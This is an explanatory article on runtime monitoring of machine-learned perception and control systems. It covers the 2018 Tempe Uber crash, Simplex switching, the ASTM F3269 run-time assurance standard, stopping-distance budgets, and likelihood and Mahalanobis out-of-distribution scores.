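# Runtime Monitoring of Machine-Learned Systems: Likelihood Scores, Committees of Monitors and Temporal-Logic Rules

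## What a runtime monitor does and why learned components need one

In runtime monitoring, a second program checks a system's inputs and outputs while the system operates and raises an alarm when its behaviour is not acceptable. Engineers have only recently begun to apply this to learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written by hand. The usual example is an object detector, a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Cars and drones use these lists to steer, so a wrong entry can kill someone. The monitor is meant to flag the wrong entry in time for something else to take over.

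*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines a monitor as a program that decides whether the current execution of a system satisfies a stated property, and outputs yes or no. If φ is the property and ‖φ‖ is the set of all executions that satisfy it, the monitor checks whether the current execution belongs to ‖φ‖. It does this by reading a trace, a time-ordered record of the execution. For an object detector, the trace might list the objects in every video frame with their labels and confidences. If φ is "no tracked car vanishes for a single frame", the trace car, car, nothing, car violates φ, so the monitor outputs no. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) divides the work into three steps: specify the property unambiguously, build the program that collects and assesses traces, and instrument the system by inserting probes that record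 the trace while disturbing the system as little as possible.

Many monitors of learned components compute a single number, the score, and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of failures that it does not flag. In an invented run of 1,000 frames, the detector errs on 50. A monitor that flags 40 of the bad frames and 19 of the 950 good ones has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2%, yet about a third of its 59 alarms are false. At ten frames a second, all 59 occur within 100 seconds, and a car that braked hard for each one would be unusable. Moving the threshold to lower one rate usually raises the other.

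### Testing, proof and monitoring

Engineers test a learned component before release, on inputs whose right answers they already know. According to Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, the main weakness of testing is where those inputs come from. Developers usually split one large dataset into training and test sets, so both come from the same distribution, and a good test result predicts little about how a robot will perform when it meets weather, places or objects missing from both. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 works and describe monitoring as an extension of testing into operation, because no test campaign covers every scenario.

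Formal verification gives stronger guarantees than runtime verification where it applies. In model checking, one of its main forms, a program examines every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows and returns a counterexample if one breaks the required property. Runtime verification is weaker because it examines only the execution that happens, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes. But formal verification is hard to apply to learned perception, for two reasons. Rahman and colleagues found that most design-time methods did not scale to networks of the size that robots use. A proof also needs a statement of what to prove, and *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) observes that such a statement is very hard to write for vision from first principles. Nobody can write a formula that specifies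 which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, so a finite set of labelled examples has to serve as the specification.

A monitor only has to check that the present trace does not break a rule, which is a smaller task than establishing that the detector is right in all conditions. But it acts late, when the system is already moving, and it helps only if the system has a fallback. Rahman and colleagues list three fallbacks: a less capable but safe system, a human operator, and a fail-safe mode. Although networks have improved, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, still pair learned components with verifiable monitors because of "long-tail faults", failures that are individually rare and hard to eliminate. They identify the monitors' limited performance as the bottleneck.

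Runtime monitoring of learned components draws on two older traditions. Researchers in runtime verification, among them Havelund and Roşu in the early 2000s, worked out how to generate monitors for ordinary software from formal properties. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) sketches this line of work. Avionics builders made monitors a standard part of fault detection, isolation and recovery. Researchers began applying both traditions to deep learning in about 2017. In 2018, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka built a monitor that stored the on-off patterns of a network's neurons on its training data and flagged any pattern it had not stored.

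### No ground truth during operation

A monitor of ordinary software can usually read the facts it needs. To check that a lift never moves with its doors open, it needs only one signal from the doors and one from the motor. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor of a perception system cannot check for errors this way. A detector can fail on a frame by missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, assigning the wrong class, or drawing the box too large or too small. To recognise any of these errors directly, the monitor would need the ground truth, the true list of objects in the scene, but a car uses a detector because it doesn't have that list.

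So the monitor must infer errors from indirect evidence, of which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan distinguish four kinds:

- Redundancy compares the output with that of another sensor or model, for instance a laser scan that shows an obstacle where the camera-based detector reports empty road. It fails when both go wrong together.
- Domain knowledge rules out the impossible, such as a pedestrian who moves thirty metres between two frames. It covers only what somebody thought to write down.
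- Consistency over time compares each output with the ones before it. A detector that overlooks the same person in every frame is perfectly consistent.
- Signs inside the network, such as an unusual pattern of active neurons, suggest that the input is unlike anything in training. The first three checks work on any perception software; this one is peculiar to neural networks.

The last kind of evidence is also incomplete, because an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model may handle some inputs from outside its training distribution correctly and still fail on inputs from within it.

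A network's own confidence is a poor substitute for a monitor. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these pictures, the digit classifier assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

The monitor's delay also matters. At ten frames a second, which the same tutorial describes as realistic for driving, a car moving at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) covers two metres per frame. If the monitor needs five frames of evidence, the car travels ten metres before the alarm sounds.

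### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44.3 mph. The system's later labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

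| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle, unchanged | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle, unchanged | along the lane to the car's left |
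| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully on its path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software predicted movement, which explains the third column. The software combined a goal based on an object's label (vehicles and bicycles in a lane follow the lane) with the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already located it. It discarded this history whenever the label changed. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as standing still. As a result, it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. It usually predicted that she would stay still, and when a label held for a moment, it predicted that she would move along the next lane like traffic. It did not predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.5 seconds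 before impact. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though it could sometimes predict such a path from the speed of someone it consistently labelled as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency that called for hard braking. It did not brake then because Uber, concerned about false alarms, had designed it to suppress hard braking for one second. By the end of that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and in that case it was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph. According to the NTSB's earlier *Preliminary Report*, which gives rougher figures, the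 system detected the object about 6 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 43 mph, classified it as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and determined at 1.3 seconds that emergency braking was needed.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its self-diagnosis could detect a faulty sensor or a data-recording problem, but neither had occurred. The operator was the only monitor of the driving itself, and had been looking down towards a phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and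 to stop suppressing braking.

### Three questions for a monitor

A monitor can estimate whether an input resembles the training data by fitting a probability model to the training inputs and computing the density p(x) that the model assigns to each new input x. This density is called the likelihood. A low value suggests that x is out-of-distribution, meaning that it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data; inputs that do come from it are in-distribution. A side-on view of a person on foot behind a bicycle, at night and far from a crosswalk, could plausibly receive a low score, but this is uncertain. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they did meet people crossing midblock, so such scenes may have resembled the training data. A score on the sensor input also would not have affected the decision to discard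 tracking history, which was a design flaw rather than a gap in the data.

In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) treats a vehicle as a set of committees, groups of monitored subsystems whose outputs the system compares and reconciles. She interprets the crash as an unresolved disagreement in which the vision system's label oscillated while lidar detected a moving object. The NTSB's timeline only partly supports this, since it attributes the oscillating labels to lidar itself. Radar and lidar initially classified the object differently, but both detected it. A committee could have kept the detection and discarded the label, as Gilpin's system does in a simulated replay of the crash. The car also had a second check, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had these switched off whenever its own system drove. This was partly because the two sets of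 radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's path and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The evidence from Tempe bears most directly on whether the outputs behaved properly over time. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how a trace develops, with operators such as "always" and "within five frames". One natural rule in it is label stability, which requires a tracked object to keep its class over a set number of frames. The Tempe trace broke any reasonable version of that rule well before the emergency. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the label had changed several times and the car was roughly 50 metres from the point of collision, according to the NTSB's figures.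 The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. An alarm on unstable labels could therefore have come early enough to matter. It is harder to say whether Uber could have tolerated such an alarm, because that depends on how often the labels of harmless objects changed on the same road, and Uber had suppressed the brakes because it feared false alarms.

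## Choosing what the monitor must catch and what an alarm does

The design of a monitor starts from a hazard, such as "the vehicle must not hit a person". A program cannot check that sentence, so an engineer has to turn it into a condition on quantities that the monitor can read. This is fairly easy for a mobile robot in a factory. The usual solution, given by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, is to compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that its laser scanner detects. A robot that moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a constant rate a needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop. The monitor raises an alarm when an obstacle comes closer than that, and it does not have to identify the obstacle. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the limit is about 1.4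 metres.

On a public road, an emergency brake should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish between the two. A car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. The camera image shows the difference, but only a learned detector can extract it from the pixels, and the detector is the component that may be wrong. As Ferreira and colleagues conclude, the condition the monitor checks has to refer to the detector's own input, internal values or output.

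Sometimes an independent measurement avoids the problem. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from each image, and a controller steers by that estimate. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, which the paper expresses as y = |c| − 5, where c is the actual distance according to GPS. When the aircraft is 3.5 metres off, y is −1.5, and when y is zero or above, the aircraft has violated the requirement. A monitor that uses y does not have to interpret images. However, y changes only after the aircraft has moved, so Sharifi and colleagues forecast its future values to gain time.

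### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

Researchers build monitors to catch three things that are easy to confuse: an unfamiliar input, a wrong output, and a wrong output that endangers the system. The cases below, adapted from Sharifi and colleagues and from Ferreira and colleagues, show how one can occur without another.

| What the detector does | Unfamiliar input | Wrong output | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
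| Trained in summer, it correctly labels a pedestrian in a winter coat | yes | no | no |
| It labels an ordinary roadside tree a street lamp | no | yes | no |
| It labels a horse-drawn carriage a truck, and the car keeps a safe distance | yes | yes | no |
| It misses an ordinary pedestrian in the car's path | no | yes | yes |

Labeling a carriage as a truck is harmless while the car is following it, because the car would stay behind any large vehicle. The same error might matter if the car tried to overtake and its planner expected the carriage to move at a truck's speed. A system can also be in danger without any wrong output, because some accidents come from how components interact. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, would have discarded an object's tracking history when the label changed, even if the new label had been correct.

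The meaning of an error rate depends on what the monitor must catch. The previous section's invented monitor raised 59 alarms and caught 40 of the detector's 50 errors. If only 5 of those 50 errors concern something in the car's path, at most 5 of the alarms justify braking. The monitor's 20% miss rate also doesn't show how many of those 5 errors it catches, since all 5 could be among the 10 it misses.

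An "unfamiliar" input may lie outside the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, called its operational design domain, or inside that domain but outside the part the model has learned. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this distinction with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it, though the detector may not have learned it because few training images showed it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training, and a comparison with the training images might then find nothing unusual.

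A monitor for unfamiliar inputs is the easiest to build, since it needs only the training data. A monitor for wrong outputs also requires examples of the detector's errors or rules that correct outputs obey. A monitor for dangerous outputs must also read the vehicle's speed and surroundings, and someone must work out which errors matter in which situations. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs, and they recommend using the hazard analysis to narrow the task further. They cite work by Dreossi and colleagues, who found that a learned obstacle detector's errors threatened a car only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A designer who knows those speeds and distances can ignore alarms at others.

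### Threats and places to attach a monitor

The designer also needs a list of what can cause a wrong output. Every detector fails on some inputs that closely resemble its training data. Other errors come from classes missing from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with no class for dogs. Any label the model gives the dog will be wrong, so the response to an alarm cannot depend on getting a better label.

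Changed conditions, such as night driving for a network trained on daytime images or fog thicker than the designers expected, alter the images but not the correct labels. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Sensor faults such as a blurred lens or a loose, vibrating mounting have the same statistical form, but the system can sometimes switch to a backup sensor. A backup sensor doesn't help with an overturned truck, because the image is clear and only the object's appearance is unusual. An attacker can also alter the scene, for instance by painting black lines on a road so that a network mistakes them for a lane. The attacker aims to make the network confidently wrong, and such attacks are likely to fool a general-purpose monitor too.

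A monitor can attach to the detector's input, its internal activations, its output, or the system as a whole. The descriptions below draw on the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, who warn that published experiments conflict. Matching a threat to one of these places is therefore a starting point for testing.

An input monitor can use simple image statistics to detect a faulty camera, poor light or water drops on the lens. These statistics tend to miss a dog or an overturned truck, since the image has normal brightness and noise. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, is more likely to catch such objects because it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar content badly. But two networks trained on the same images can learn different features, so the autoencoder may accept an image on which the monitored detector fails. Input monitors therefore suit sensor faults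 and changed conditions, and they work best when the detector is reliable throughout a clearly defined domain.

**Internal activations** carry information about how the detector has processed the image, which makes them useful for detecting new classes and unusual versions of known ones. Researchers have not settled which layer to read, and the best choice varies between datasets. Access is another obstacle because, as Sharifi and colleagues point out, companies often buy learned components from suppliers and cannot see their weights or training data.

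Among methods that check a model's output, adjusted confidence scores take little computation and have shown promise against new classes, changed conditions and attacks, but they are less good at finding the model's actual errors. Checks of consistency over time suit ordinary errors better because they can work even when the input looks normal. Against attacks, a monitor can run the network again on slightly altered copies of the image and check whether its answer stays the same. This takes several passes per frame, which a car's computer may not have time for.

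A monitor of the whole system can use a second sensor or the vehicle's own motion. A second camera or a lidar can expose a missed object whatever caused the miss. Such a sensor can check where things are and what shape they have, but a lidar cannot read the number on a speed-limit sign. The vehicle's motion, such as its distance from the centreline, reflects every threat, including those nobody listed, but only after the error has begun to move the vehicle.

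Developers can also train the detector itself to estimate its uncertainty or reject difficult inputs, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) gives a reason to keep the safety monitor separate. Engineers use a monitor because they cannot show that the learned function is reliable enough, so they need stronger evidence for the monitor than for the function. If the monitor sits inside the function, they must either accept weaker evidence for the monitor or produce the stronger evidence for the whole function, which is what they were trying to avoid.

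### Responses to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to discard the suspect output. This works for a phantom object that appears for one frame, but it doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no output to discard. If the monitor wrongly flags a real pedestrian, discarding the detection causes the system to miss that pedestrian, which is the kind of error the monitor was meant to prevent. Ferreira and colleagues suggest the less drastic option of replacing an uncertain label with a broader one, so that an object that might be a car or a truck becomes a "vehicle".

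The system can also hold the last good output or extrapolate from it. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor for a taxiing aircraft like the one above. One of its fallbacks is dead reckoning, which calculates the present position from the last trusted position, the speed and the heading. Holding an output becomes inaccurate quickly. If a car holds the position of a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 metres per second, the error is 0.75 metres after half a second and 6 metres after four seconds. Holding therefore suits gaps of a few frames. The paper's rules ignore short dropouts because the aircraft's controller corrects for them.

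Slowing down is useful when the monitor cannot identify exactly what is wrong. Under the braking limits of Uber's software, a car needs about 39 metres to stop from 43 mph, but only about 13 from half that speed. A full emergency stop is also possible, but Ferreira and colleagues note that it can itself be dangerous on a motorway. They also consider it hazardous to hand control to a person when the situation calls for a fast reaction, as it did in Tempe.

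A monitor can also correct a controller's command instead of switching abruptly to a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that gradually modify the command as the system nears a safety limit. Both methods need a mathematical description of the safe states, and the theory of switching shows how to obtain one.

### The Simplex architecture

Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998, and Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 as a way of "using simplicity to control complexity", according to *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A simpler, verified baseline controller is on standby, and a decision module chooses between the two. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised,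 and a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The decision module must switch to the baseline controller before the system reaches an unsafe state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy all the safety constraints. Recoverable states are admissible states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller can prevent the crash. A common method is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step and to switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

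Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, calculated when a delivery robot should switch from its advanced controller to its baseline controller. The robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path on a pavement two metres wide. The advanced controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The baseline controller steered towards a point on the path one metre ahead, at no more than half the robot's top speed. They simulated the baseline from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each to find the region from which it reliably brought the robot back. Within that region the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path. Because the robot can move 0.05 metres in one control period, they set the switching limit that much lower, at 0.631 metres.

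On a simulated course with sharp corners, the learned controller alone strayed up to 1.375 metres, and a deliberately undertrained version strayed up to 2.753 metres. Inside the Simplex architecture, these figures fell to 0.708 and 0.936 metres, so both versions met the 1-metre requirement. But both exceeded 0.681 metres, because the random paths had not included corners that sharp. The safety guarantee therefore depended on which paths had been simulated. Simplex also removed nearly all of the learned controller's speed advantage. The fully trained version averaged 0.730 metres per second alone and 0.492 inside Simplex, compared with 0.490 for the baseline alone.

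Switching back needs a stricter condition than switching out. If the learned controller regained control as soon as the robot was within 0.631 metres, it could push the robot out again at the next step, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly. Engineers call this chattering, and it can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. Jäger and colleagues prevented it with a dwell time, a minimum period under the baseline controller. They chose 12.45 seconds, the longest the baseline took to return to the path in simulation, and they name this wait as one reason for the loss of speed.

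Another solution is hysteresis, which sets the limit for switching back well inside the limit for switching away. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a function V(x) that grows as the state x moves away from its target. The baseline controller can recover while V(x) is at most c, and it gives back control only when V(x) ≤ αc, with α between 0 and 1. If V were the square of the robot's distance from its path and α were 0.25, a robot that switched to the baseline controller at 0.63 metres would switch back at 0.32 metres.

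*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) also considers how fast the safety margin is changing. Control returns only if the margin h is at least mη times its rate of change, where η is the length of a time step and m is the number of steps for which another switch should be unlikely. With ten steps of 0.05 seconds and a margin that changes by 0.4 metres per second, h must be at least 0.2 metres. This rule of thumb is acceptable because returning too early causes chattering but no accident, as long as the switch to the baseline still works.

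### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International has turned this pattern into a standard for aircraft, F3269, written mainly for drones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the method run-time assurance. The part that engineers cannot certify by the usual means, such as a neural network, is the complex function, and the fallback is the recovery function. The system works as follows:

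1. An input manager checks incoming data and marks impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output, or both with a trigger threshold.
3. Within the threshold, a switch passes on the complex function's output.
4. Beyond the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch passes on that function's output instead.
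5. If the recovery function brings the aircraft back within the threshold, the monitor may return control. If it cannot, it keeps control and holds the aircraft inside a wider set of limits, the predefined bounds.
6. If the aircraft leaves the predefined bounds, the run-time assurance system has failed.

The designer must also calculate where this protection applies. If M is the set of operating points where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R is the set where at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, the system covers only their intersection, M ∩ R. For example, a monitor that works only in daylight and a recovery function that needs GPS together cover only daylight flight with GPS. The standard forbids using the system outside M ∩ R. It also recommends that the false alarm rate be acceptable and tells designers to prevent frequent switching (chattering),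 but it sets no figures and prescribes no method.

A human can be either the complex function or the fallback. The standard's main example is a ground collision avoidance system like the one the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters. The pilot is the complex function, and an autopilot takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then gives control back once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the reverse for a learned autopilot, with the pilot as a second fallback behind an automatic one.

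F3269 is harder to apply to learned perception than to learned control. A recovery function may use only data that the input manager has validated, and a car with only cameras for sensors may have no such data about pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues observe that it is often hard to design a simple controller that can locate objects without machine learning, so vision-based systems usually fall back on braking or a human driver. The standard also covers only one aircraft at a time. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) notes that the standard has no mechanism for telling the other drones in a swarm why one of them has switched.

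### A time budget

F3269 requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. At 43 mph (19.2 metres per second) and 10 frames a second, a rule that waits for five frames delays braking by 0.5 seconds, during which the car travels 9.6 metres. With Uber's braking limits, the car then needs another 39.2 metres to stop, for a total of 48.8 metres. In Tempe, a five-frame rule that began counting 2.7 seconds before impact, with about 50 metres to go, would have stopped the car with about a metre to spare. One more frame of processing time would have used up that margin.

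The same budget also gives the time available before braking. If the detector can first detect a person at 60 metres, the car has 20.8 metres, or just over a second (about ten frames), for everything that comes before braking. At 45 metres it has three frames. A five-frame rule would then trigger braking too late, and the car would reach the person at about 7 metres per second (16 mph). The wait between monitor updates also adds delay. He and colleagues typically run their monitor once or ten times a second. Once a second may be enough for a slowly taxiing aircraft, but this car could travel up to 19.2 metres further before braking.

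A graded response recovers much of the lost distance. Suppose the car brakes gently, at up to 2 m/s², on the first suspicious frame and brakes fully only after the fifth. Under the same limits, it stops in about 40.5 metres instead of 48.8, mainly because the brakes have already begun to build up force. If the alarm is false, the car has slowed by about 0.6 m/s.

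## Building a likelihood score

The quickest score to compute is the softmax confidence, which a classifier already produces. The classifier's last layer assigns each class i a number vᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ). The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and a monitor can raise an alarm when it is low. If the logits for car, truck and bus are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in "car" is 94%.

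This score only compares the known classes with one another. Subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an object with weak evidence for all three classes, with logits of −6, −9 and −10, also counts as a car with 94% confidence. The exponential also exaggerates differences, so doubling the original logits raises the confidence to 99.7%. This is how the digit classifier that Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan tested could be so confident about pictures of clothing. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to another digit classifier in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, its average confidence was 91%.

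Even so, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence ranks inputs fairly well. Their measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random acceptable input gets a better score than a random unacceptable one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC for separating digits from noise was 0.90, because real digits usually received confidence even higher than 91%. For separating right answers from wrong ones, it was 0.97 on digits and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. So softmax confidence can rank inputs, but a designer who reads 91% as the chance of a correct answer will set the threshold too low.

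One adjustment that needs little computation is to divide all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 3, the confidence in the car above falls from 94% to 61%. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan found that T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing and still let the digits through. They criticise their own test because clothing was the only unfamiliar data they tried.

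### Fitting a density model

Softmax confidence leaves out how common inputs of this kind were in the training data. A density model estimates exactly that. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, credit Bishop with proposing likelihood as a measure of novelty for neural networks in 1993. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, an early paper on the subject, tested a novelty measure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The procedure has four steps:

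1. Choose the space in which to describe an input x: raw pixels, the network's internal features, or sensor readings such as speed and heading.
2. Collect acceptable data and fit a model p to them, usually by choosing the parameters that give these data the highest average log p(x).
3. In operation, compute log p(x) for each new input.
4. Raise an alarm when the result is below a threshold.

The choice of space matters most. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a camera frame has millions. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, point out that simple density estimates such as histograms often fail with so many dimensions. Network features are fewer (1,024 for one common image classifier) and emphasise what distinguishes the classes, but they may omit a detail that the network has learned to ignore. Sensor readings are the fewest and the easiest to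 model, but they describe the vehicle better than the scene.

The data used to fit the model determine which inputs count as unfamiliar. A model fitted to the detector's own training images flags whatever is new to the detector. If it is instead fitted to a wider sample of the operational design domain, it flags conditions outside the domain but accepts a rare European traffic sign that the detector never learned. Either sample will have gaps because, as Hodge and colleagues observe, some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record. A monitor may therefore flag near-collisions because too few were recorded.

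Flexible models can also overfit badly. According to Duarte and colleagues, a model with enough capacity and no regularization ends up putting all its probability on the training examples. A monitor built on such a model would flag every new input. Developers detect overfitting by checking the likelihood the model assigns to held-out data.

The score has no absolute meaning either. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on the units. Switching one feature from metres to centimetres lowers every log p(x) by log 100, or about 4.6. A log-likelihood of −7 is high or low only in comparison with the scores of acceptable data, so the threshold has to be set from those scores.

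### The Gaussian score and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density model in wide use is a Gaussian, which needs only the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For d features,

log p(x) = −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π.

Only the first term depends on x. The quantity D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The likelihood falls as this distance grows, so a monitor can use either.

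Suppose a monitor checks the width and height of the boxes a detector draws around cars. In acceptable data, the widths average 100 pixels with a standard deviation of 20, the heights average 80 with a standard deviation of 16, and the correlation between them is 0.9, because a nearer car looks both wider and taller. The detector reports a car 130 pixels wide and 56 high. Each number is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, which is unremarkable, since about 13% of widths and 13% of heights are at least that far from the mean. A rule that checks each feature separately and allows three standard deviations accepts the box.

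For two features a and b, measured in standard deviations from their means, with correlation r, the formula becomes D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²). For this box a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, so D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. A box 130 wide and 104 high has a = b = 1.5 and D² = 2.4. The log-likelihoods are −29.3 for the wide, flat box and −8.0 for the tall one, so the flat box is almost two billion times less probable. If the data are Gaussian, about 31% of acceptable boxes lie at least as far out as the tall box, and fewer than one in a billion lie as far out as the flat one.

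*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied this score to the features of image classifiers, using a separate mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix for all classes together. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean, so an image counts as familiar if its features are close to the mean of any one class. Lee et al. expected Gaussian features because, if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse does not follow, since other distributions can produce the same form.

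Their results were still good. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. The Mahalanobis score detected 96% once they combined scores from several layers and shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it. These additions produced most of the gain, but they take more computation.

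Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Gaussian assumption on larger classifiers and found that it often fails. One of their models, SwinV2-B, classified 87.1% of images correctly, but at a 5% false-alarm rate its Mahalanobis score accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in the NINCO test set. The score for a less accurate network (84.5%) accepted only 31.3%. In SwinV2-B, the length of the feature vector, ‖φ‖, varied far more within and between classes than a Gaussian allows, and the score largely followed that length. Images with short feature vectors, including plain black images, tended to pass as familiar.

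Müller and Hein address this by dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting and scoring, so that only its direction counts. This consistently improved detection across 44 models, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. For SwinV2-B, it also roughly halved their measure of how far individual classes depart from the shared covariance, from 0.26 to 0.12. The normalized features may still not be Gaussian. In a Gaussian, 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, but Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, guarantees only 89%. A designer who expects 0.3% false alarms from a three-standard-deviation rule could therefore get up to 11%.

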